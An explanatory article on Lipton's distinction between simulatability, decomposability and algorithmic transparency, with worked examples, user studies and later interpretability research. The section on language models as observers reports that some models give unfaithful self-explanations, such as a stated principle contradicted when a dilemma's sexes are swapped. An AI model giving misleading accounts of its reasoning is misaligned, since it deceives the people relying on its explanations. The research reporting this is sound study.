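# Lipton's three levels of model transparency: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

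## The question Lipton asked and the three answers he separated

In machine learning, transparency means some understanding of how a model works. Its opposite is the black box, a model whose inputs and outputs people can see while the steps in between stay obscure. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) argued that someone who calls a model transparent could mean any of three things: that a person can work through the whole model (simulatability), that each of its parts has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or that people understand the algorithm that trained it (algorithmic transparency). A model can have one and lack the others, and Lipton used this to challenge the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not.

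### Models, features and training

Lipton confined the paper to supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict an answer from past examples that include the answer. The belief he wanted to test concerns models of this kind, so he left reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, to others. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook Lipton co-wrote, illustrates supervised learning with house prices. Each past sale is an example. Its features, or input variables, are the floor area, the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the walking time to the centre of town. The sale price is the label, which is what the program learns to predict.

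A model computes a prediction from features. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers inside the model that are set by training. Training typically starts with random values, measures how far the predictions are from the known labels, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats. The learning algorithm is the procedure that makes these adjustments. After training, people can use the model on cases whose labels aren't yet known.

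A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. Suppose a contractor charges 350 dollars for three hours of work and 250 dollars for two. The linear model that fits both bills is 100 dollars an hour plus 50 dollars for turning up, so the weight is 100 and the constant is 50. With more features the form stays the same. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, writes it as

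f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ,

where each X is a feature, each w is its weight and β is the constant.

A decision tree sends each case through a series of tests chosen during training, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150, until the case reaches an endpoint that gives the prediction. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and a deep network has many of them. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Networks often take in nearly raw data. For example, a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels enters as 120,000 numbers. A large network can have billions of weights, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them in advance.

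### A claim without a definition

By the mid-2010s, researchers were publishing many models that they described as interpretable, often without saying what the word meant. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition but had not written it down, or the term had no settled definition. If it had none, claims about which models were interpretable had "a quasi-scientific character", as Lipton's 2018 version for *ACM Queue* puts it. His reading of the literature suggested that the term had no settled definition, because researchers gave different reasons for wanting interpretability and attributed it to properties with little in common.

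Even so, the contrast between linear models and neural networks was taken as obvious. Räz quotes a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, as saying that linear models often provide "an adequate and interpretable description" of how inputs affect the output. Lipton offered more casual evidence in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an April 2015 post on the data-science site KDnuggets. He reported that a Google search for "neural network black box" returned 2,410,000 results. Replacing "neural network" with "logistic regression", a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, returned 600,000, and most of those articles mentioned logistic regression only as the interpretable alternative. Search counts are a poor measure of what researchers believe, but the belief is easy to find in print.

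That post, which Lipton wrote as a doctoral student, already contained much of the argument. He asked whether a linear classifier with a million features is easier to understand than a neural network, and he separated understanding a model from understanding the algorithm that selected it. He first named the three levels in the paper, which he presented in June 2016 at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop in New York. A revision of March 2017 kept them and expanded the discussion around them. *ACM Queue*, a magazine for software practitioners, published a rewritten version in its May–June 2018 issue, and *Communications of the ACM* published the article that October. The definitions barely change between versions, though some of the surrounding remarks differ.

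Lipton writes that people want interpretability for trust, clues about causes, transfer to new conditions, useful information and (in the later versions of his paper) fairness.

The meaning of "interpretability" has remained unsettled since. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed it among the field's suitcase words, terms that pack several meanings together, and warned that authors who seem to be debating each other may have different concepts in mind. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) still found no agreed formal definition and proposed its own. Practitioners also use the word differently. Of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable, and ten took interpretability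 to concern the model's inner workings.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Before describing the three levels, Lipton divided interpretability methods into two groups. He used "transparency" for methods that address the question "how does the model work?" and "post-hoc" for those that address "what else can the model tell me?"

A post-hoc explanation is information drawn from a trained model that doesn't have to show how the model works. It can be a sentence of text, a saliency map (an image that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output), or a comparison with other cases. An explanation by comparison might be that the model classifies a tumour as malignant because, by the model's measure, it closely resembles certain other tumours. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because developers can add them to a black box afterwards without making it less accurate.

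However, the explanation may not match the calculation. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may end up with plausible but misleading ones. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, took the objection much further. She mainly criticises fitting a simple model to imitate a complicated one. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and if it agreed perfectly nobody would need the original. Even an imitation that agrees closely may calculate its results differently. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin objects that age and criminal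 history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race where the original does not.

Her argument is strong against imitations but weaker against the tumour comparison, since nobody offers the similar tumours as a copy of the model's arithmetic. Those tumours may still mislead a doctor who takes them for the whole reason for the model's output.

In the March 2017 revision, Lipton added that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation "is not absolute". The 2018 versions omit this remark, though borderline cases are easy to find. The 2016 paper includes one, a recommender system by McAuley and Leskovec that explains its suggestions with words from product reviews. The part of the system that handles the review text is also involved in training, so Lipton judged the explanation "not fully post-hoc". Studying a trained network to find out what one of its internal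 numbers does is also a borderline case, because the work happens after training but its goal is to understand the mechanism.

### One risk score, three questions

Lipton distinguished three levels of transparency, which apply to the whole model, its components and the training algorithm. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning algorithm, for example because they can prove that training reaches a unique solution.

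A small example shows how far apart these are. The 2015 post discusses a model that predicts diabetes, and mentions sugar intake, body mass index and exercise among its features. Cut down to those three, and with weights invented for the purpose, it might be

score = 0.05 × sugar (grams a day) + 0.4 × body mass index − 1.5 × exercise (hours a week).

A patient who eats 80 grams of sugar a day, has a body mass index of 30 and exercises for four hours a week scores 4 + 12 − 6 = 10. A clinic that flags everyone above 8 would flag this patient.

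Anyone can do that sum on paper, so the score is simulatable. It is also decomposable, since each feature is familiar and each weight is easy to interpret. An extra hour of exercise a week, for example, takes off 1.5 points. We can know all this without knowing where the weights came from. A statistician may have found them by least squares, choosing the weights that minimise the total squared error over a set of patient records. Provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others, she can prove that one best set of weights exists, and a colleague who repeats the procedure on the same records will get the same numbers. The weights might instead have come from an old trial-and-error script that nobody at the clinic understands. The model would then lack algorithmic transparency, even though the formula would be identical and the patient would still score 10.

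The other two levels, simulatability and decomposability, can also fail separately. If the three features are replaced with unlabelled blends of laboratory measurements, the sum takes no longer to compute, but nobody can say what a weight of 0.4 means. If the model instead keeps the familiar features and adds 10,000 more that are as easy to understand as body mass index, each weight has a plain meaning, but working out a prediction by hand is impractical. With enough records, the proof about least squares holds in both cases.

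Räz distinguishes between understanding how training produces a model and understanding the fixed model that results, and studies only the second. Lipton's term "transparency" covers both kinds of understanding.

The clinic could also tell the patient that body mass index raised the score more than anything else, which is a post-hoc explanation. This model is small enough for the clinic to confirm that the explanation is exact. If the model had a million features, an explanation that named only the few largest contributions could leave out most of what produced the prediction.

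### What Lipton drew from the division

Lipton's main conclusion is that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. If they mean a form of transparency, they can show directly that the model has it. If they offer post-hoc explanations, Lipton asks them to state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. He thought the familiar claim about linear models was uncontroversial for algorithmic transparency, but for simulatability and decomposability it depends on how many features the model has and how heavily processed they are.

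Some researchers now name the sense of transparency they mean. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and tagged each method with one of Lipton's levels. They labelled decision trees simulatable, linear regression decomposable, and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, algorithmically transparent. But each label covers a whole type of model, whereas for Lipton a particular tree may be simulatable and a much deeper one not.

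Lipton also noted that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. Nobody can step through the computation in a doctor's brain, say what each neuron contributes, or prove that medical training leads to a unique result. People explain their decisions post hoc, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produces the decision. Lipton cites admissions officials who attributed their decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, explanations that journalists and social scientists found often disguised racial or gender discrimination. This weakens the argument that machines should be transparent because human decision-makers already are. There are still reasons to hold machines to a higher standard, because a hospital system can apply one faulty model to every patient and has long-established ways of holding a doctor to account.

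Lipton's last conclusion warns that some arguments against black boxes appear to rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. Insisting on transparent models, he wrote, might win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back health care in the longer term. Rudin calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate. By an interpretable model she means roughly what Lipton means by a transparent one. She writes that complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. She also reports that COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors, is no more accurate than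 three if-then rules about age and past crimes. Billa and colleagues cite a more recent comparison, by Kruschel and colleagues, as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, though it covers mainly one family of models for tabular data.

Lipton and Rudin disagree less than their titles suggest. Lipton's warning applies where transparency would mean giving up predictive power, and Rudin presents evidence that models for tabular data can often be transparent with little loss of it. Images are harder for her case. She grants that deep learning brought major gains there, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. They could not plausibly build in simulatability, because a network that recognises photographs does far more arithmetic than anyone could work through by hand. For tasks like that, how much predictive power people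 must give up for transparency depends on which of the three levels they require.

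## Simulatability: can a person work through the whole model?

Lipton describes simulatability in two ways that don't quite match. In the strictest sense, he writes, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. His more practical test is whether a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Both imply that an interpretable model must be simple, which fits the common view that a sparse linear model, in which most of the weights are zero, is more interpretable than a dense one fitted to the same inputs. But the practical test is easier to pass, because a careful person can work through a long calculation line by line without having the whole model in mind.

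### Total size and computation per prediction

A person can work out a single prediction quickly with some models even when the model is large. Lipton's example is the decision tree, whose total number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of the path from the first test to an endpoint. He therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed to make a prediction.

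Consider a full binary tree of depth 10. Every test has two outcomes, and every case goes through ten tests before it reaches an endpoint. The number of nodes doubles at each level, so the tree has

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 nodes.

Of the tree's 2,047 nodes, 1,023 are tests and 1,024 are endpoints, but a prediction takes only 10 comparisons. Another level of tests would add one comparison to each prediction and bring the tree to 4,095 nodes.

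The right measure depends on what the person wants to know. A patient can check her own result with ten comparisons, without reading the other 1,013 tests. A regulator who wants to know whether the tree ever treats older patients differently may have to read every test. In a linear model the two measures are usually the same, because every weight enters every prediction. They differ when most features are zero in any one case. A linear model that classifies reviews by their words may have tens of thousands of weights, one for each word in its vocabulary, but a review of 100 words uses at most 100 of them.

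The definition also depends on what counts as a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that this is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude.

That is still a wide range, but it rules some models out. At ten seconds per multiplication, a linear model with a million features would take a person almost four months without a break. A neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has nine weights and four constants, and the same person could work through it in a few minutes. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A compact neural network may be more transparent than any of them if they are large enough.

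### When people do the arithmetic

Experiments can show whether people manage such calculations in practice. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and had each of them work out by hand the outputs of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The tree was presented as a flow chart, and the other two as worksheets that spelled out each multiplication and addition, with one page for each layer of the network.

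After working out the model's yes-or-no answer, participants had to say what the answer would be if one input changed slightly. For the two worksheet models, they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing the sum. For both tasks, the researchers had in mind a defence lawyer who may want to check that a client's risk score is correct, and to argue about how far small changes in the client's details would have moved it.

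The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had made a full effort. The table shows how many answered correctly.

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the output | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both correct | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

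Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on each question. People did better than that on every question except the network's "what if" question, where their results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. On the plain calculation, people were not significantly more accurate with logistic regression than with the network. Slack and colleagues suggest this may be because the two worksheets were so similar.

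People did worse with the network than with the other models when they had to predict the effect of changing an input. Of the 556 who had calculated the network's output correctly, 61% also got this second question right, compared with 72% for logistic regression and 83% for trees. Some of those 556 had guessed correctly by luck, but the pattern still suggests that people can work through a network's arithmetic without learning much about how it responds to its inputs.

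The researchers also counted the operations in each prediction to measure how much computation a person has to do. Each test in a tree took three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the node was an endpoint, and choosing a branch. Two more came at the end, so a path of depth 5 took 17 operations and a path of depth 10 took 32. Participants took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy also fell clearly for trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two models. Some people spent more than 30 minutes on a network, and participants consistently failed on the largest networks. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that people may struggle above about 100 operations.

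These results don't settle Lipton's point about compact networks and huge linear models. The study had no large linear models, because its synthetic data had only two, three or five inputs. The researchers had planned a version with ten inputs but dropped it because pilot participants took too long. The operation counts of the networks and the logistic regressions also didn't overlap, so the results can't separate the effect of model type from the effect of the number of operations. Participants also followed worksheets, so they never had to decide what to calculate next.

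### What people do with visible weights

Being able to simulate a model might help people decide when to rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Each participant had a model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and saw either its coefficients or a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model varied.

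In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those with the visible two-feature model guessed the predictions best, but they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, their estimates would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

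The researchers also invented an apartment that the model would price far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom while ignoring the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

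In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the coefficients had distracted people from the odd apartments. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning half of the participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the coefficients again did worse than those who couldn't, but with it there was no significant difference. Participants in this experiment weren't asked to guess the model's prediction, so they can't simply have stuck to a high guess of their own.

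In the first two experiments, participants who saw the eight-feature model's weights had the worst results, even at guessing the model's predictions. They could have worked out the sum on paper, but nobody made them, and most people who want a rough price probably won't multiply eight numbers to get one. The participants were also laypeople working with a single kind of model, and some weights may have looked wrong to them, such as the negative one on the total number of rooms. The researchers, however, used the visible coefficients to work out what sort of apartment would make the model fail. So visible weights can help someone looking for errors, even if they hinder someone busy with another task.

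### From calculating to predicting

The apartment study already used "simulation" more loosely than Lipton does. Participants guessed the model's output on a price scale, and the researchers measured how close each guess came, regardless of how participants arrived at it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) adopts this looser sense, defining a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. This property can be called behavioural simulatability to distinguish it from Lipton's. It doesn't require that anyone be able to calculate the model's output by hand, as Lipton's does.

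Hase and Bansal used two tests, both adapted from a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and predicts the model's output for an altered version of the input.

In such tests, an explanation can reveal the answer. One popular method, LIME, fits a small linear model around a single case and reports its weights along with a predicted probability, from which anyone can read off the output. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They compared each person's accuracy before and after the explanations, and balanced the cases the model got right and wrong so that people couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

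Thirty-two students gave more than 2,100 responses about neural networks that classified film reviews and predicted incomes from census records. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped the students predict the models' outputs in any test. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and a method that compares each case with typical examples raised it by almost 10 points on the counterfactual tests. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which explanations would help them on the counterfactual tests.

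Lipton co-authored a study that uses "simulatability" in the later sense. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had 173 people guess whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and then edit the reviews to make the model less confident. One of the models was a linear model based on word counts, and some participants saw its coefficients as highlights on the words during the training rounds. Those who saw the highlights guessed its output correctly 54.5% of the time, and those who didn't were correct 53.1% of the time, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

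This result is only weak evidence against the simulatability of linear models in Lipton's sense, because participants made their guesses without the coefficients in front of them. With a list of the weights and the rules for counting words, a person could look up each word in a review and add up the score.

In the editing task, however, people who had trained with the coefficients lowered the linear model's confidence by 8.9 points on test reviews, compared with 5.9 for the others. Nobody saw highlights on these reviews. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations between words and outputs without understanding how all the factors combine.

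Their most effective explanation for BERT, a neural language model, came from a linear model they trained to imitate it. Highlights and a list of key words from the linear model helped people lower BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on test reviews, compared with 9.2 without help, but people predicted BERT's output no better than before. Rudin's objection that an imitation may calculate differently from the original still applies, since the key words were useful for manipulating BERT whether or not it weighted them as the linear model did.

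### When language models replace the human observer

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as the observers. The models under study often generate the explanations too, as written reasons for their answers. These are post-hoc explanations in Lipton's terms.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets. In a typical item, a model judges from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a second patient who differs in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

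normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, for example, the normalised gain is 7/25, or 28%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations from every model raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 answered that a car should continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it answered that the car should swerve.

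Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did consistently better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, which the researchers read as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. The unrelated models had no access to the original model's workings, but on the researchers' figures their explanations still produced about 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism.

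*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. In the study, language models acted as observers and predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. Observers scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so an observer that always gave the true answer would have scored 0.5. To score higher, observers must have made some of the same mistakes as the classifier, perhaps because both had picked up similar associations from text.

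Adding explanations brought small gains with three of the four observers. The gains were clearest on the hardest task, which involved easily confused emotions. Poché and colleagues hypothesize that the observers mostly solve the task themselves and largely bypass the explanations, but they tested only observers with up to 15 billion parameters. Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" didn't solve the problem, because the best-scoring explanation was then one that only revealed which label stood for which class.

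So we can learn very little about an explanation from a high raw prediction score. The positive results of Mayne and colleagues are consistent with this, because they subtract the score an observer gets without the explanation.

Language models may also be poor substitutes for people in these tests. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people and language models GPT-4's explanations of its answers to yes-or-no questions. The accuracy of 28 people's predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Across explanations from three models, the accuracy of strong language-model judges rose by about 15 points on average, and that of weak ones by about 30. On the items that people also judged, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

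*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reported mixed results on model behaviour that the researchers had found in ordinary use. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An observer had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. The observer predicted no better with three tools that read a network's internal activity than with the transcript alone. The tools' output often included both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

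Training models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour worked better, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. Models trained to write explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident and often wrong details. Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access, since a second model learned to predict the first one's behaviour just as well from the same data. In a footnote, they define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not an account of the model's internal computation.

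### Predicting the output without knowing the mechanism

Transparency in Lipton's sense means understanding a model's mechanism, but people can predict a model's outputs without understanding how it works. A nurse who has watched the clinic's three-feature diabetes score flag several hundred patients might notice that it nearly always flags heavy patients who don't exercise. She might learn to predict the result 95% of the time without ever seeing the formula's weights. If the clinic replaced the formula with a large neural network that gave each patient the same result as the formula, she would still be right 95% of the time, so her accuracy can't show that she understands the mechanism in use.

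The difference matters most when a prediction fails. If a patient's result surprises the nurse, she can't tell whether the software made a mistake or her rule of thumb doesn't fit this case. A colleague who has the three weights can find out by doing the sum. Similarly, the defence lawyer can't check a client's risk score using an explanation that only makes most scores predictable. The lawyer needs the inputs, the parameters and a calculation short enough to finish.

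## Decomposability: does each part mean something?

Decomposability, the second of Lipton's three levels, requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. A person can finish a calculation without knowing what any of its numbers stand for. In Lipton's examples of decomposable parts, a tree node picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a linear weight gives the strength of association between one feature and the label. The number of parts doesn't matter, so the diabetes score with 10,000 extra features is still decomposable.

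### Models made of curves

Lipton's definition matches what Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, called intelligibility, meaning that users can understand how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They studied generalised additive models, which have the form

g(E[y]) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here E[y] is the average outcome the model predicts for a case, and each x is a feature. Each f is a shape function, a curve that turns the value of one feature into a contribution to the total. The link function g puts the outcome on a scale where the contributions add up. It leaves a quantity such as a price unchanged and converts a probability to log-odds. If every curve is a straight line, this is an ordinary linear model. If the curves bend, a reader can still plot each one and study it alone, because no term involves more than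 one feature.

One of their datasets relates the strength of 1,030 concrete samples to their age and ingredients. The curve for cement is nearly straight, but the curves for water and age are not, so a linear model would mislead a reader by giving each of them a single slope. Allowing curves also cut the typical prediction error from 10.4 to 4.9. A random forest, which combines many unrestricted decision trees, did about as well, with an error of 5.0.

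Additive models do worse when features matter in combination. In a task that separates the letters A to M from N to Z, the best additive model was wrong 17% of the time and the random forest 6%. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) therefore adds a few terms that each depend on two features. A reader can still plot each of these terms, as a surface instead of a curve.

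It is less clear what counts as a part of these models. In the most accurate versions from 2012, each curve is the sum of many tiny decision trees, most with two to four endpoints, and nobody would try to give every threshold in those trees a meaning. The model passes Lipton's test if the curves count as its parts, which is how Lou and colleagues saw them, but not if the parameters do. Lou and colleagues also wrote that even linear models lose intelligibility when they have hundreds of terms, so their use of "intelligibility" covers some of what Lipton treated separately as simulatability.

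### What the inputs must mean

To interpret a weight as the association between a feature and the label, a reader has to know what the feature is. Lipton points out that some models with anonymous or highly engineered features are therefore not decomposable, however simple their arithmetic.

A model can be less accurate when its inputs are meaningful. For example, one decision tree classifies the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, using five features that anyone can describe: the image's average brightness, the brightness of its outline, its number of corners, its width and its height. Some of its tests make obvious sense, such as labelling very narrow images as 1. But the tree classifies only 33% of its training images correctly with three levels of tests, and about 50% with ten. A tree that tests single pixels reaches 50% with three levels, though it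 isn't clear why those pixels are the right ones to test.

Each pixel has a plain description, the brightness of one spot, but that doesn't help explain why the spot matters. In a linear classifier for the same digits, a single pixel's weight is equally unhelpful, but all the weights for the digit 0 make sense as a group, because they form a rough ring around a blank centre when laid out as an image.

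Lipton argues that deep networks have an advantage here, because they tend to take raw or lightly processed features, while linear models often need heavily engineered ones to compete. As evidence, he uses a study he did with Kale and Wetzel. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) predicted 128 diagnoses from the records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. The raw inputs were hourly values of 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, with markers for missing values. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, could use these directly. For the simpler models, the researchers also designed 1,040 features that summarised the measurements and the pattern of missing values over several time windows.

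The table gives the best results as AUC, the probability that the model scores a correct diagnosis above an incorrect one. A model that scored each diagnosis only by how common it was would get 0.713.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | Engineered | 0.847 |
| Non-recurrent neural network | Raw | 0.842 |
| Non-recurrent neural network | Engineered | 0.867 |
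| Recurrent neural network | Raw | 0.873 |

Lipton later cited this as a case where linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks only "at the cost of decomposability". The figures support a weaker claim, because the engineered features closed a little under half of the gap between logistic regression and the recurrent network. The non-recurrent network, rather than logistic regression, came close to the recurrent network's performance.

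The loss of decomposability is also a matter of degree. Many of the engineered features are ordinary summaries, such as a patient's highest heart rate or the slope of a line fitted to the heart rate readings. Others are harder to interpret, such as the standard deviation of the missing-value marker, which is largest when a measurement is missing exactly half the time. A doctor could learn that definition and still not know what to make of the feature's weight. The recurrent network's inputs are easier to understand, but Lipton's definition also covers parameters and calculations, and the network's two layers of 128 memory cells come with no explanation of what each of these is for.

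The missing-value markers also show how readable weights limit a linear model. Suppose missing heart rates are entered as zero, and the model has a weight w for heart rate and a weight θ for the marker. Whenever the heart rate is missing, the marker adds θ to the score, exactly as if the model had filled in a heart rate of θ/w. This fully explains θ, but it also means the model must fill in the same value for every patient. Lipton and colleagues point out that one patient's heart rate may be missing because they went for a walk, and another's because of an emergency. A recurrent network can use the rest of the record to tell these cases apart, but then the marker no longer has one fixed effect a reader could look up.

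### A weight that changes sign

A weight can be easy to misread even when every input is familiar. Lipton warns that weights are sensitive to which features are chosen and how they are processed. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

The invented figures below show how this can happen with old age alone. In this example, older people are more likely both to catch flu and to be vaccinated.

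| Group | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 old people | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| 1,000 young people | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

Vaccinated people have less flu in each age group but more flu overall, because most of them are old. A linear regression that has only vaccination as an input gives, in percentage points,

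risk = 9.2 + 7.2 × vaccinated,

where "vaccinated" is 1 for people who have had the vaccine and 0 for everyone else. If the regression also includes age, it gives

risk = 4.8 − 6 × vaccinated + 22 × old.

The weight on vaccination has gone from plus 7.2 to minus 6 with the same people and the same outcomes. Minus 6 isn't the difference in either age group. It is the average of minus 10 for the old and minus 2 for the young, and it leads the model to predict an impossible risk of minus 1.2% for vaccinated young people. A term for people who are both old and vaccinated, like the pairwise terms that Lou and colleagues added to their models, fixes this:

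risk = 4 − 2 × vaccinated + 26 × old − 8 × (vaccinated and old).

This model reproduces all four rates exactly, but the weight on vaccination is now minus 2 and applies only to the young.

All three weights correctly describe what their models do. The first model does add 7.2 points for vaccination, so the example doesn't make it less transparent if transparency means understanding the mechanism. The danger is in using the weight to draw conclusions about the world. A reader who took plus 7.2 to mean that vaccination causes flu would be wrong, and even minus 6 measures the vaccine's average effect only if nothing besides age distorts the comparison. A careful explanation of the weight has to include the other inputs, for example "six points lower, on average, among people in the same age group". With 10,000 features, most of them correlated with others, such explanations stop being intuitive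 long before the arithmetic becomes hard to describe.

### Looking for the parts of a neural network

Linear models at least have an obvious list of parts, whereas researchers have to find a useful list for neural networks. The natural candidates are single neurons, single parameters and attention heads (the units that let a language model draw on earlier words in a text). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that these often have no clear role of their own. Many researchers suspect that networks spread each feature (here meaning a pattern the network represents internally) over many neurons, and that each neuron helps represent many features.

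Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of one layer from a long list of candidate patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at the texts or images that activate each pattern and try to describe what they have in common.

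To judge such a method, we need to know how much of the network's behaviour is preserved when the proposed parts replace the original. One measure is how much of its training compute the original network needed to predict text as well as the altered one. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), when a sparse autoencoder of 16 million patterns replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute.

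A different approach is to train networks that are easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

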